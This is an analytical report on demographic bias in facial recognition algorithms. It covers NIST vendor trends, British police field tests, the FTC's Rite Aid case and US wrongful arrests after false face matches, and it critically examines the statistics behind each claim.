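In an appendix to its 2026 report, FAS tracked individual companies' algorithms through successive versions. This is more informative than comparing the best algorithm of 2019 with the best of 2025, because those came from different companies. FAS started with the 20 most accurate systems in the March 2025 one-to-one table, which came from 12 companies, and kept the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions. For each company, it calculated whether the ratios by region, sex and age had risen or fallen over time.

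Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing (ROC) had reduced all three ratios. SenseTime's had grown. The other four companies had mixed results.

FAS measured the trend by the correlation between the date and the ratio, which runs from −1 (a perfectly steady fall) to 1 (a perfectly steady rise). This shows how steady a change was, but not how large. Suppose one company's ratio goes from 20 to 19, 18 and 17 over four evenly spaced versions, and another's goes from 20 to 5, 6 and 4. The first gets a correlation of −1 and the second −0.8, although the second company's ratio fell much further. Even with no real trend, four versions would give a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction about one time in five.

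FAS found that all three ratios fell for three of the eight companies. If each ratio were as likely to rise as to fall, independently of the others, this would happen by chance for about one company in eight. The result suggests more than luck, but the three ratios probably tend to move together, which would make it more common for all three to fall by chance.

Idemia's record is the most convincing because it doesn't rest on the correlations alone. In 2019, its search algorithm already had very similar false alarm rates for Black and white Americans. Three years later, Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported the company's announcement that its false match rates in the one-to-one test were nearly identical across groups. Idemia also described its algorithm as more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors. The article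 doesn't specify which fairness measure Idemia used, and the choice can make a large difference, as the four invented groups show.

Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* claims that in June 2023 its algorithm had the lowest worst-case false match rate of any in NIST's test "by a substantial margin". The company is describing its own product, but the measure is useful because it shows operators the risk to the most exposed people and can't be improved by making results worse for the best-off group. Paravision also reported that its algorithm missed less than 0.65% of genuine pairs in every group, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

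These companies don't seem to have lost accuracy as their gaps narrowed. Idemia's 2022 algorithm had the fourth-best result in three of NIST's photo categories. In March 2026, ROC's newest algorithm had the fourth-lowest miss rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photos. FAS's figures end a year earlier, so they don't cover that version, but ROC at least stayed near the top after its earlier ratios fell.

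### How far to trust the ratios

FAS points out that ratios for narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, are less certain because there is less data and because dividing one uncertain number by another adds to the uncertainty. The rarity of false matches is a bigger problem. If NIST had seen only 10 false matches among the East European men, chance alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 195 to 750, instead of 358. NIST uses over a billion pairs in all, so the real count may be much higher. Comparing the worst and best of 50 groups also tends to exaggerate the gap, because their results are partly due to chance. The ratio of 23 between regions is more trustworthy, since it draws on ten groups in each region and ten algorithms.

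Mislabelled photos are a weaker objection to the largest gaps, as they were for the Somali results in 2019. FAS notes that wrong labels may be more common in some countries than in others. But they could explain a rate of one in 50 only if about one in every 50 pairs of supposedly different women showed the same woman. Labelling errors that were equally common everywhere would hide part of the gap. For example, if the true rates were 4 and 2,000 per 100,000, adding 3 mislabelled pairs to each would make them 7 and 2,003, reducing the ratio from 500 to 286.

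It is unclear whether ratios measured on good portraits carry over to poor images. Poor photos may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody has fully worked out which. FAS cites some evidence that gaps grow as the task gets harder. Neither statement includes a number that a police force could apply to its own camera footage.

The most direct challenge to NIST's figures comes from Brendan Klare, who led the 2012 experiment on training data and is now chief scientist of a face recognition company. He told FAS that in practice the company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups, far below NIST's ratios. FAS cites this as a personal communication and gives no data or test name.

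Klare could be right about his own customers even if NIST is also right. A company that works mostly with American customers might compare Black and white Americans rather than West Africans and Poles, and those gaps were already smaller in NIST's 2019 mugshots. Lowering the threshold or counting missed matches together with false ones would also shrink the ratio. Or his company's algorithm may be one of the better ones. Without knowing which groups were compared, the threshold and the number of errors, readers can't tell which of these explains the 1.5, and a buyer shouldn't assume that ratio applies to another company's product.

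## How systems perform in police and shop use

Most people in NIST's photos deliberately faced the camera. Police and shops film people who are walking past, in shadow, wearing sunglasses or partly hidden behind someone else. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, argue that NIST's near-perfect accuracy figures are a poor guide to accuracy in such conditions. They accept that 14% of the photos now come from service-desk webcams, but consider these too controlled as well. They also object that NIST's galleries contain at most 12 million people, while some companies search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet.

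Critics have a strong case that facial recognition systems make more errors on the street than NIST's scores suggest. But Grother and colleagues replied to a similar objection in 2019 that the gap in false matches between demographic groups appears even in good portraits. Tests on portraits can't measure how large that gap is on the street.

Canmetin and colleagues cite an independent review that could confirm as correct only eight of 42 matches from the Metropolitan Police's early trials in London. The unconfirmed matches were not necessarily wrong, and the force has since upgraded its software.

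### Actors in the crowd

Testers can count errors on the street only if they know who is walking past. In the summer of 2022, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran a test for the police forces of London and South Wales by sending 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies plus some police cadets, through the crowds at five real deployments. The laboratory then replayed the video through the forces' software, NeoFace V4 from the Japanese company NEC (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

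The laboratory used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photos, split evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. London's real watchlists held fewer than 10,000, but a list that short would have produced too few false alarms to study. The table shows how many volunteers the software mistook for someone on the list in about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Walks by listed volunteers recognised |
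|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| 0.60 (default) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 94% |
| Share of walks | 26% | 29% | 45% | |

With looser settings for detecting faces, the recognition rate at a match threshold of 0.60 rose to 89%. Mansfield found a statistically significant difference by ethnicity at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, but not at 0.60 or above, and recommended that police use 0.60 or higher where possible.

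A difference that is "not significant" is weak evidence of equality when only six people are involved. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, so if ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the six would be white is about 3%. That isn't proof of a difference, because odd patterns are easy to find after seeing the results. Under the laboratory's rules, a system counts as "equitable" whenever a difference is not statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one.

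The better argument for a threshold of 0.60 is that false alarms were rare for everybody. Mansfield estimated one per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000, or roughly four to six a day at the London deployments, which filmed 24,000 to 38,000 people daily. With a list that matched the make-up of London's arrests, the estimated rate was 1 in 4,300 for Black men and below 1 in 10,000 for white men. At 0.56, it was 1 in 920 for Black women.

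The laboratory also searched the custody photos with still pictures of the volunteers, and the correct person ranked first every time. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a summary from Science & Technology in Policing, reports "no demographic performance variation" for this kind of search. That is true of finding the right person, but in searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery, a stranger's photo scored 0.56 or more for 17 of them, 11 of whom were Black. The volunteers' pictures were far better than most police evidence, because the photographers generally took another if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut.

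### The Police National Database

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which has about 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on the volunteers' still photos from 2022, with a gallery of about 180,000. The Home Office published the results in December 2025.

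The table gives each group's false positive identification rate at five thresholds. The last row gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the gallery.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
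| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Correct person found | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

Newspapers reported that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 column, where white women's 0.1% rate appears to rest on a single false positive, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. In the 0.70 column, where there were many errors, the ratio was about five. Black women's 9.9% rate at 0.80 is reasonably reliable, with a standard error of 2.6 points, and neither male nor female white volunteers had a similar rate.

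A threshold of 0.90 eliminated the false positives, but the software still failed to return 17% of Black men who were in the gallery, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

In this kind of search, a false positive mainly puts at risk the person in the custody photo, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the CCTV still. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would wrongly be ranked first if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of these wrong candidates but made up 1% of arrests, and Asian men would be 27% but made up 7% of arrests. The estimate assumes a gallery with equal numbers from each group, which the national database almost certainly does not have.

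The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery. Unless Cognitec's software adjusts its scores for database size, as some search algorithms do, false positives at any given threshold would be much more common in real searches than in the table.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

A minister told Parliament that the Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). According to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias that September, and their national council ordered a higher threshold. A month later the council reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

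The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias. It is less clear whether the police also lost many genuine leads. On the laboratory's photos, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of correct matches. If police photos were that good, the 14% of searches that still gave a result would imply that the right person was in the database about 15% of the time, and that most of the results lost at the higher threshold were strangers. But CCTV stills are worse, and a correct match on a blurred face scores lower, so some of the lost leads were probably real. A sensible decision required a count of how many results had turned out to be right, but the 56% and 14% only measure how often searches gave a result.

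The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which threshold forces now use. The Home Office does say that at the operational threshold, the software finds the right person over 99% of the time if they are in the gallery. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for Black women who weren't in the gallery returned a false match. That rate is hard to reconcile with the department's description of the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

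The main defence of police use is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every candidate, and that police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence. These checks presumably catch many errors. But FAS warns that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on difficult faces, where a reviewer may be unable to correct them. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, first heard of the bias the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on 5 December 2025.

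Part of the problem was old software. The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when version 5.9 was available, and the company's later algorithms had lower false match rates in NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Upgrading might have reduced the bias with fewer lost leads for the police.

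The Home Office has instead bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to begin operational testing in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces had used the old one. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) records that the department chose Idemia for its new national matching service. Idemia has a good record on false positives in NIST's tests.

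### Two tests of the same cameras

Essex Police use live recognition software from Corsight. In the first half of 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's camera vans in Chelmsford while officers were using them, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the force's usual threshold of 55 out of 100, the system recognised 50.7% of the actors on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

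The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports 89% for the same product at the same threshold. The laboratory reused its 2022 video, filmed on bright days, and took each volunteer's watchlist photo on the day of the walk. Those conditions probably explain some of the 38-point difference, but it isn't clear how much. Even a test with real street video may not predict accuracy on another street.

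The Cambridge researchers found that the system recognised Black participants significantly more often than others, and men more often than women. In the laboratory's test, it recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. More Black volunteers had attended on the day when recognition was best. If the effect is real, a Black person on the watchlist is more likely to be caught than a white person on it, which is a different kind of unfairness from stopping innocent people.

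The evidence on false alarms is thinner. The Cambridge test produced six false alarms, four of them for Black participants, who accounted for 24% of the observations. Chance alone would give four or more out of six about 3% of the time. The researchers called the result "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

The laboratory's test supports the same conclusion. With a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 180,000 people, the system gave false alarms on 2.67% of Black women's walks past the camera and on none of white people's. The laboratory scaled the rate for Black women down to about 1 in 375 for a watchlist of 18,000, which is still above the national police guideline of fewer than 1 in 1,000. For a list of 1,800, the rate would be about 1 in 3,700, which meets the guideline. At a threshold of 55, the system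 gave false alarms for only three people, two Black and one Asian.

False alarms were rare at 55, and the few people affected were mostly Black. The claim in Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification is therefore too strong.

The force stopped using the cameras after a deployment in August 2025 and resumed in April 2026, with the threshold still at 55. The national police scientific adviser had advised against going below 50 without exceptional need, because that risks more false alarms, and against going above 55, because that risks missing offenders. Corsight says it has since changed the software to reduce the disparity. If Essex now uses the changed version, neither study tested the software in current use.

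In its earlier paperwork, the force promised to set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" for fairness. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the 2022 test of NEC's software. That test could not show whether 0.6 was fair on Corsight's scale.

Records from real deployments look much better than either test. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists 2,586,230 faces, 350 correct alerts and four false ones. After the restart, Essex reported no false matches among 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The earlier rate would produce an average of about 0.5 false alerts in that many faces, so zero is not evidence of improvement. These records also leave out every wanted person the cameras missed, and four false alerts are too few to compare demographic groups.

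### Rite Aid

Shops rarely disclose anything comparable. The best-documented example is the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against it in December 2023. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters and troublemakers. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Even an algorithm with equal error rates would therefore have exposed non-white customers to more than their share of false alarms.

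Rite Aid's watchlist contained tens of thousands of images, many of them of poor quality. Staff took them from security cameras, their own phones and news stories. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it, did not track how often alerts were wrong, and gave employees too little training to judge the alerts.

The FTC did not know who each customer was, so it could not calculate a false positive rate. It relied partly on implausible patterns of alerts. One watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. A very poor image would be expected to match that many people, though the entry could also have shown someone whose face is unusually easy to confuse with others.

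The FTC also alleged that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. The algorithm, the images and the make-up of the watchlist could each have contributed to this difference. In response to alerts, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

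Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and stopped more than three years earlier. In the settlement, it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

### Why there are so few field tests

The British tests of NEC's, Cognitec's and Corsight's software all used the same group of roughly 400 volunteers, only 60 of them Black women. A few unusual faces can change the results for a group that small. In the laboratory's searches with NEC's software, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why. When Corsight's software was set to a threshold of 50, ten people caused all 21 false alarms. The Chelmsford study adds another 188 people, but it covered only one town and one product.

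A larger test would be expensive. Getting about ten false alarms in each of six groups, at a true rate of 1 in 6,000, would take 360,000 walks past the camera, or 36,000 volunteers walking ten times each. The laboratory avoided this by using an oversized watchlist and scaling the results down, which works only if false alarms increase in proportion to the list. It couldn't use the ordinary crowd because nobody knew who those people were.

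Researchers also need permission from a police force or shop to study its system. Canmetin and colleagues think research on real-world performance is missing largely because it is so difficult to do independently, and they want secure access to data from real deployments. Such data would help only if it included the people the system did not flag. Essex Police does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so researchers cannot tell from its alerts alone whether the system misses some groups more than others.

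## Wrongful arrests after a face recognition match

By July 2026, police in the United States had wrongly arrested at least 15 people after false face recognition matches, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The ACLU filed the complaint for one of them, Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. His lawyers describe nearly every step between the camera image and his arrest, which makes his case a useful guide to how these arrests happen. Their account is one side of a lawsuit, and both local police agencies declined to comment on it, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

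### From a camera image to an arrest

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security video. The man's face in these photos was blurred, partly in shadow and turned to one side. Dillon's lawyers believe police used these photos for the face recognition search, although officers could have taken a sharper image from the video itself.

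A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search. The office can use a shared Florida system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photos. In a gallery that large, somebody will usually resemble a blurred face whether or not the culprit is in it, so an innocent person can come up as a match just by being the closest lookalike.

The sergeant then reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The 93% is a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. If the next man on the list had scored 92%, the result would have looked much weaker.

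The detective, Scott O'Connell, compared the faces himself. Dillon remembers O'Connell saying on the phone that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the video and was "convinced it was you". Dillon replied that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

An officer then showed a line-up of six photos to the restaurant's manager, who had seen the man that night but had not heard what he said to the girl. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The software had chosen Dillon because he resembled the man in the video, so her choice did not independently confirm the match. Police normally choose the other photos, the *fillers*, to resemble their suspect, so the fillers tend to look less like the culprit than the suspect does.

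An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

- If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%.
- If they pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, a pick raises it only to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.40) = 60%.

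O'Connell's warrant application repeated the "93% match" and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, it left out that the manager had called the man a regular customer, that licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date, and that Dillon had denied everything. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks later, but he needed almost a year to clear the arrest from his record.

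The fact that a name came from facial recognition can also get lost when investigators pass it on. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Williams spent six months in jail for crimes in a state she had never visited.

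### Two arrests in Detroit

Robert Williams's arrest in January 2020 was the first of these cases to become public. Someone had stolen designer watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, and the software flagged Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match for the thief, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). A witness then picked him from a photo line-up. Police took him from his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Jones (2026) recounts that officers showed him two images from the shop's camera after he had spent a night in custody, and he told them, "No, this is not me."

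Three years later, Detroit police made a similar mistake, although more people checked the result. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). In January 2023, a man told police that he had given a woman a lift and that one of her companions had then stolen his car at gunpoint. A woman later returned his phone to a petrol station, where a security camera filmed her. The still that police used was not sharp, and a hat covered her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

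The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Porcha Woodruff. An analyst then reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. A detective put Woodruff's photo in a line-up, using a different picture from the one the search had found, a mugshot from 2015. The victim picked her and explained that he had spent hours with the woman. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant.

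The police had another lead from the day before the line-up, when they caught a man driving the stolen car. He called the woman Trinidad and said he was Facebook friends with her. Woodruff's lawyers argued that the lead detective, LaShauntia Oliver, did no further investigation after the victim made his choice in the line-up.

Officers arrested Woodruff at her home on the morning of 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, and Oliver realised at once that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video. But Oliver believed she could not ignore a valid warrant, and she failed to reach the prosecutors that day. Woodruff had contractions in her cell. She left custody at 7 p.m. and went to hospital. Michigan Public (2025) put her time in custody at about ten hours. The charges remained in place for another 19 days.

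Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons". But to defeat the warrant, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate, and Oliver had not known about the pregnancy. A police record did mention a tattoo on Woodruff's arm, which Oliver had not seen on the woman in the video, but Levy thought there could be innocent reasons for that. She also found that officers have no legal duty to investigate further when they know of nothing that points to innocence. This gives police little incentive to look for such evidence, because they don't have to disclose what they haven't found.

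Detroit had changed its rules by then. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, its police can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. The website Humanoid Liability reports that the city also paid him $300,000. The rule would probably have prevented the warrant for Woodruff, because the other evidence concerned what the woman in the video had done and did not identify her as Woodruff.

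### Christopher Gatlin and Angela Lipps

Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault after a facial recognition search with a grainy picture of a man whose hood partly hid his face. FAS reports that they had no corroborating evidence. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name. FAS dates the arrest to 2020 and the ACLU dates it to August 2021, so 2020 may be the year of the assault.

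Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, was babysitting four children in Tennessee in July 2025 when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. A face recognition search had returned Lipps as a possible match, and prosecutors had charged her with eight felonies.

She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been more than 1,200 miles away during the thefts, and she was released on Christmas Eve with four cents and no winter coat. She had lost her home, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills from jail.

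In September 2026 Lipps sued Fargo and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not match the description of the woman on camera. According to her complaint, the search used the photo on the fake ID, and Heck did not disclose this. If that photo showed someone other than the woman using the ID, even a perfect algorithm would have led police to the wrong person. Lipps also alleges that Fargo police had no policy or training on facial recognition, and that police in neighbouring West Fargo had thought the result was too weak to support charges.

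### Counting the cases

The table lists the other known cases by date of arrest. A dash marks a detail missing from the ACLU and news accounts used here.

| Person | Arrest | Police force responsible | Time in custody | Race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Feb 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 10 days | Black | Sued |
| Michael Oliver | Jul 2019 | Detroit | 3 days | Black | Charges dropped; sued |
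| Kimberlee Williams | Jun 2021 | Three Maryland counties | 6 months | White | Charges dropped |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Mar 2022 | Maryland transit police | — | Black | — |
| Randal Quran Reid | Nov 2022 | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | — | Black | Sued |
| Jason Killinger | Sep 2023 | Reno, Nevada | — | — | — |
| Robert Dillon | Aug 2024 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Overnight | White | Charges dropped; suing |
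| Alain Vizcay Osorio | 2024 | Florence, Kentucky | — | Black | Charges dropped; suing |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Oct 2024 | Phoenix, Arizona | — | — | — |
| Trevis Williams | Apr 2025 | New York City | — | — | — |
| Beau Burgess | Aug 2025 | Orlando, Florida | — | — | — |
| Jalil Richardson | — | Jacksonville, Florida | Nearly 3 months | — | Charges dropped May 2026 |
| "Nick" | — | Jacksonville, Florida | — | — | Cost him $45,000 |

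Published totals of these arrests have risen quickly. Marketplace's *How facial-recognition technology can lead to wrongful arrests* (2023) counted at least five in April 2023. In 2026, FAS counted at least nine in March, Yu and Wessler counted 14 in April, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counted "over a dozen" in June. The ACLU's total of 15 in July matches its April list plus Richardson. Osorio and a 38-year-old father, whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, are not on that list and bring the total to 17.

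FAS's figure of nine was probably based on an older list, since by the ACLU's dates, news outlets had reported at least 11 of the 14 cases by the end of March. The increase from nine to 14 does not mean that police made five wrongful arrests in a month. Arrests can also take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams's took almost five years and Gatlin's more than three, so more arrests from 2024 and 2025 will probably become public.

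Many people never learn that a face recognition search led police to them. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. In the case the brief concerns, an Ohio detective wrote in a warrant application that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", without mentioning software. In Miami, about 2,500 searches led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, and police told fewer than 7% of the defendants about the search, according to the AI Incident Database.

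If only 7% of wrongly arrested people found out that police had used face recognition, the 17 known cases would imply about 240 in all. This figure is only illustrative, because Miami may be unusual and innocent people have more reason to investigate how police found them.

The total also depends on what counts as a wrongful arrest. The ACLU's April list does not include Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015. Lynch insisted that the match was false but could not get the records he needed to challenge it. Francisco Arteaga is not on the list either. New Jersey authorities held him for four years after what the AI Incident Database describes as a misidentification.

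### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers can remove bad candidates and still select an innocent person. The investigator in Woodruff's case discarded 72 of the 73 faces but kept an innocent woman's, and two colleagues then agreed with him.

Extra reviewers help less when they all look at the same poor image. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts a close lookalike 30% of the time. If three reviewers made their mistakes independently, all three would accept the lookalike 2.7% of the time (0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30). But if the faces look so alike that the reviewers all make the same mistake, the rate at which all three accept the lookalike stays near 30%. FAS prints the camera still from Robert Williams's case beside his photo and notes that people find it hard to tell whether the two images show the same man.

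The ACLU reports that even professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches. It does not say how many of those errors were accepting a stranger and how many were missing the right person, so the figure does not show how often examiners would approve an innocent candidate. Many of the officers in these cases were not examiners. In Parks's case, the detective's only further step was to compare the suspect's photo with Parks's mugshot, according to Garvie (2023).

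The ACLU blames *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. Alex Hanna, research director of the AI institute DAIR, told Bendeck (2026) that the technology has a "veneer of infallibility". O'Connell's reported certainty fits this explanation, but he might have been just as certain about a tip from a colleague. To test for automation bias, researchers could show officers the same pairs of faces with and without a claim that software had matched them.

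The known wrongful arrests show that reviewers, witnesses and magistrates can all accept the same false match. They can't show how often human review works, because when a reviewer rejects a false match, nobody gets arrested and no journalist hears about it.

### Does the accuracy gap explain who gets arrested?

All five people in the April 2023 count were Black men. In January 2024, the ACLU (2024) told the federal government that every publicly known victim was Black. By that August, six of the seven publicly known victims were Black, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT*. The ACLU attributes this pattern to higher false match rates for Black people. Those rates may be part of the explanation, but the same pattern could appear even if the software were equally accurate for all groups.

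If the person in a crime-scene image is Black, most of the candidates a search returns will usually be Black too, whichever algorithm police use. The race of those arrested therefore depends heavily on whom police search for. The first six known victims were all Black, and three of the cases came from Detroit, where roughly three quarters of residents are Black. If three quarters of the searches there and half of those elsewhere were for Black suspects, and every search carried the same risk of a wrongful arrest, the chance that all six victims would be Black would be about 5%. With shares of 90% and 70%, it would be about 25%. Without the real shares, the race of the six victims is weak evidence about the algorithms.

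The makeup of the gallery also matters, since a group that is over-represented in it supplies more convincing lookalikes. The other-race effect may then make a witness more likely to confirm a false match in a line-up. Publicity could also skew the list of known cases, since lawyers and journalists who had read about racial bias in the software may have looked harder for Black victims.

An accuracy gap could still contribute to a wrongful arrest by moving a stranger up the candidate list or raising the stranger's score. Showing that this caused a particular arrest would require repeating the search with the same image, gallery and software version. In Dillon's case, there is no sign that O'Connell asked which algorithm had produced the match.

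Several of the more recently reported victims are white, including Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* suggests that more such cases could weaken the argument that the technology is biased. These cases do make bias a weaker explanation for wrongful arrests in general, but the technology can have a higher error rate for one group and still make many errors in another. This is particularly so if police search driver's licence photos, which include people who have never had a mugshot taken. The article also reports that the top-ranked algorithms now have very low differences in accuracy between groups, which is too broad a claim because even the most accurate algorithm in NIST's March 2025 table had a wide gap in false matches between regions.

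Researchers could separate these causes only if police departments published how many searches they run for each group and how many of the leads turn out to be wrong. They would also need to rerun some searches on a demographically balanced gallery to distinguish the algorithm's effect from the database's.

### Are corroboration rules enough?

Police value face recognition because it gives them a name when they have no other lead. FAS reports that it led to 2,878 arrests in New York in the first five years of use, and that it has helped identify victims of child sex trafficking. A few dozen wrongful arrests nationwide would be a small share of all arrests that begin with a face recognition search. But the New York figure does not show how many of those arrested were guilty, or how many cases police would have solved anyway.

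Defenders of the technology also argue that police can prevent these mistakes by treating each result as a lead and confirming it before an arrest. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's shared system told ABC News that its results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must establish probable cause by other means. It blamed Dillon's arrest solely on the officer.

An officer who checked whether Dillon had been in Jacksonville Beach would have had strong reasons to doubt the match. Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy that results were only investigative leads, but it did not specify what evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that follow-up can make a false match seem more reliable, because a witness may pick the same lookalike.

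Trevis Williams's arrest in New York in April 2025 shows why it matters how police check a face recognition match. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. According to the ACLU, every case on its list, including his, involved a line-up or another visual identification after the search. A rule that accepted any second identification would therefore not have protected him. Photos of faces reveal little about height, so a witness could pick him without noticing the difference, but comparing his height with the suspect's would have raised an obvious doubt.

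Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the person's face. Bank records cleared Lipps, and in Parks's case police had fingerprint and DNA evidence but did not wait for the results. A strict rule requiring such evidence before an arrest would sometimes stop police from arresting a guilty person, and the published case counts don't show how often.

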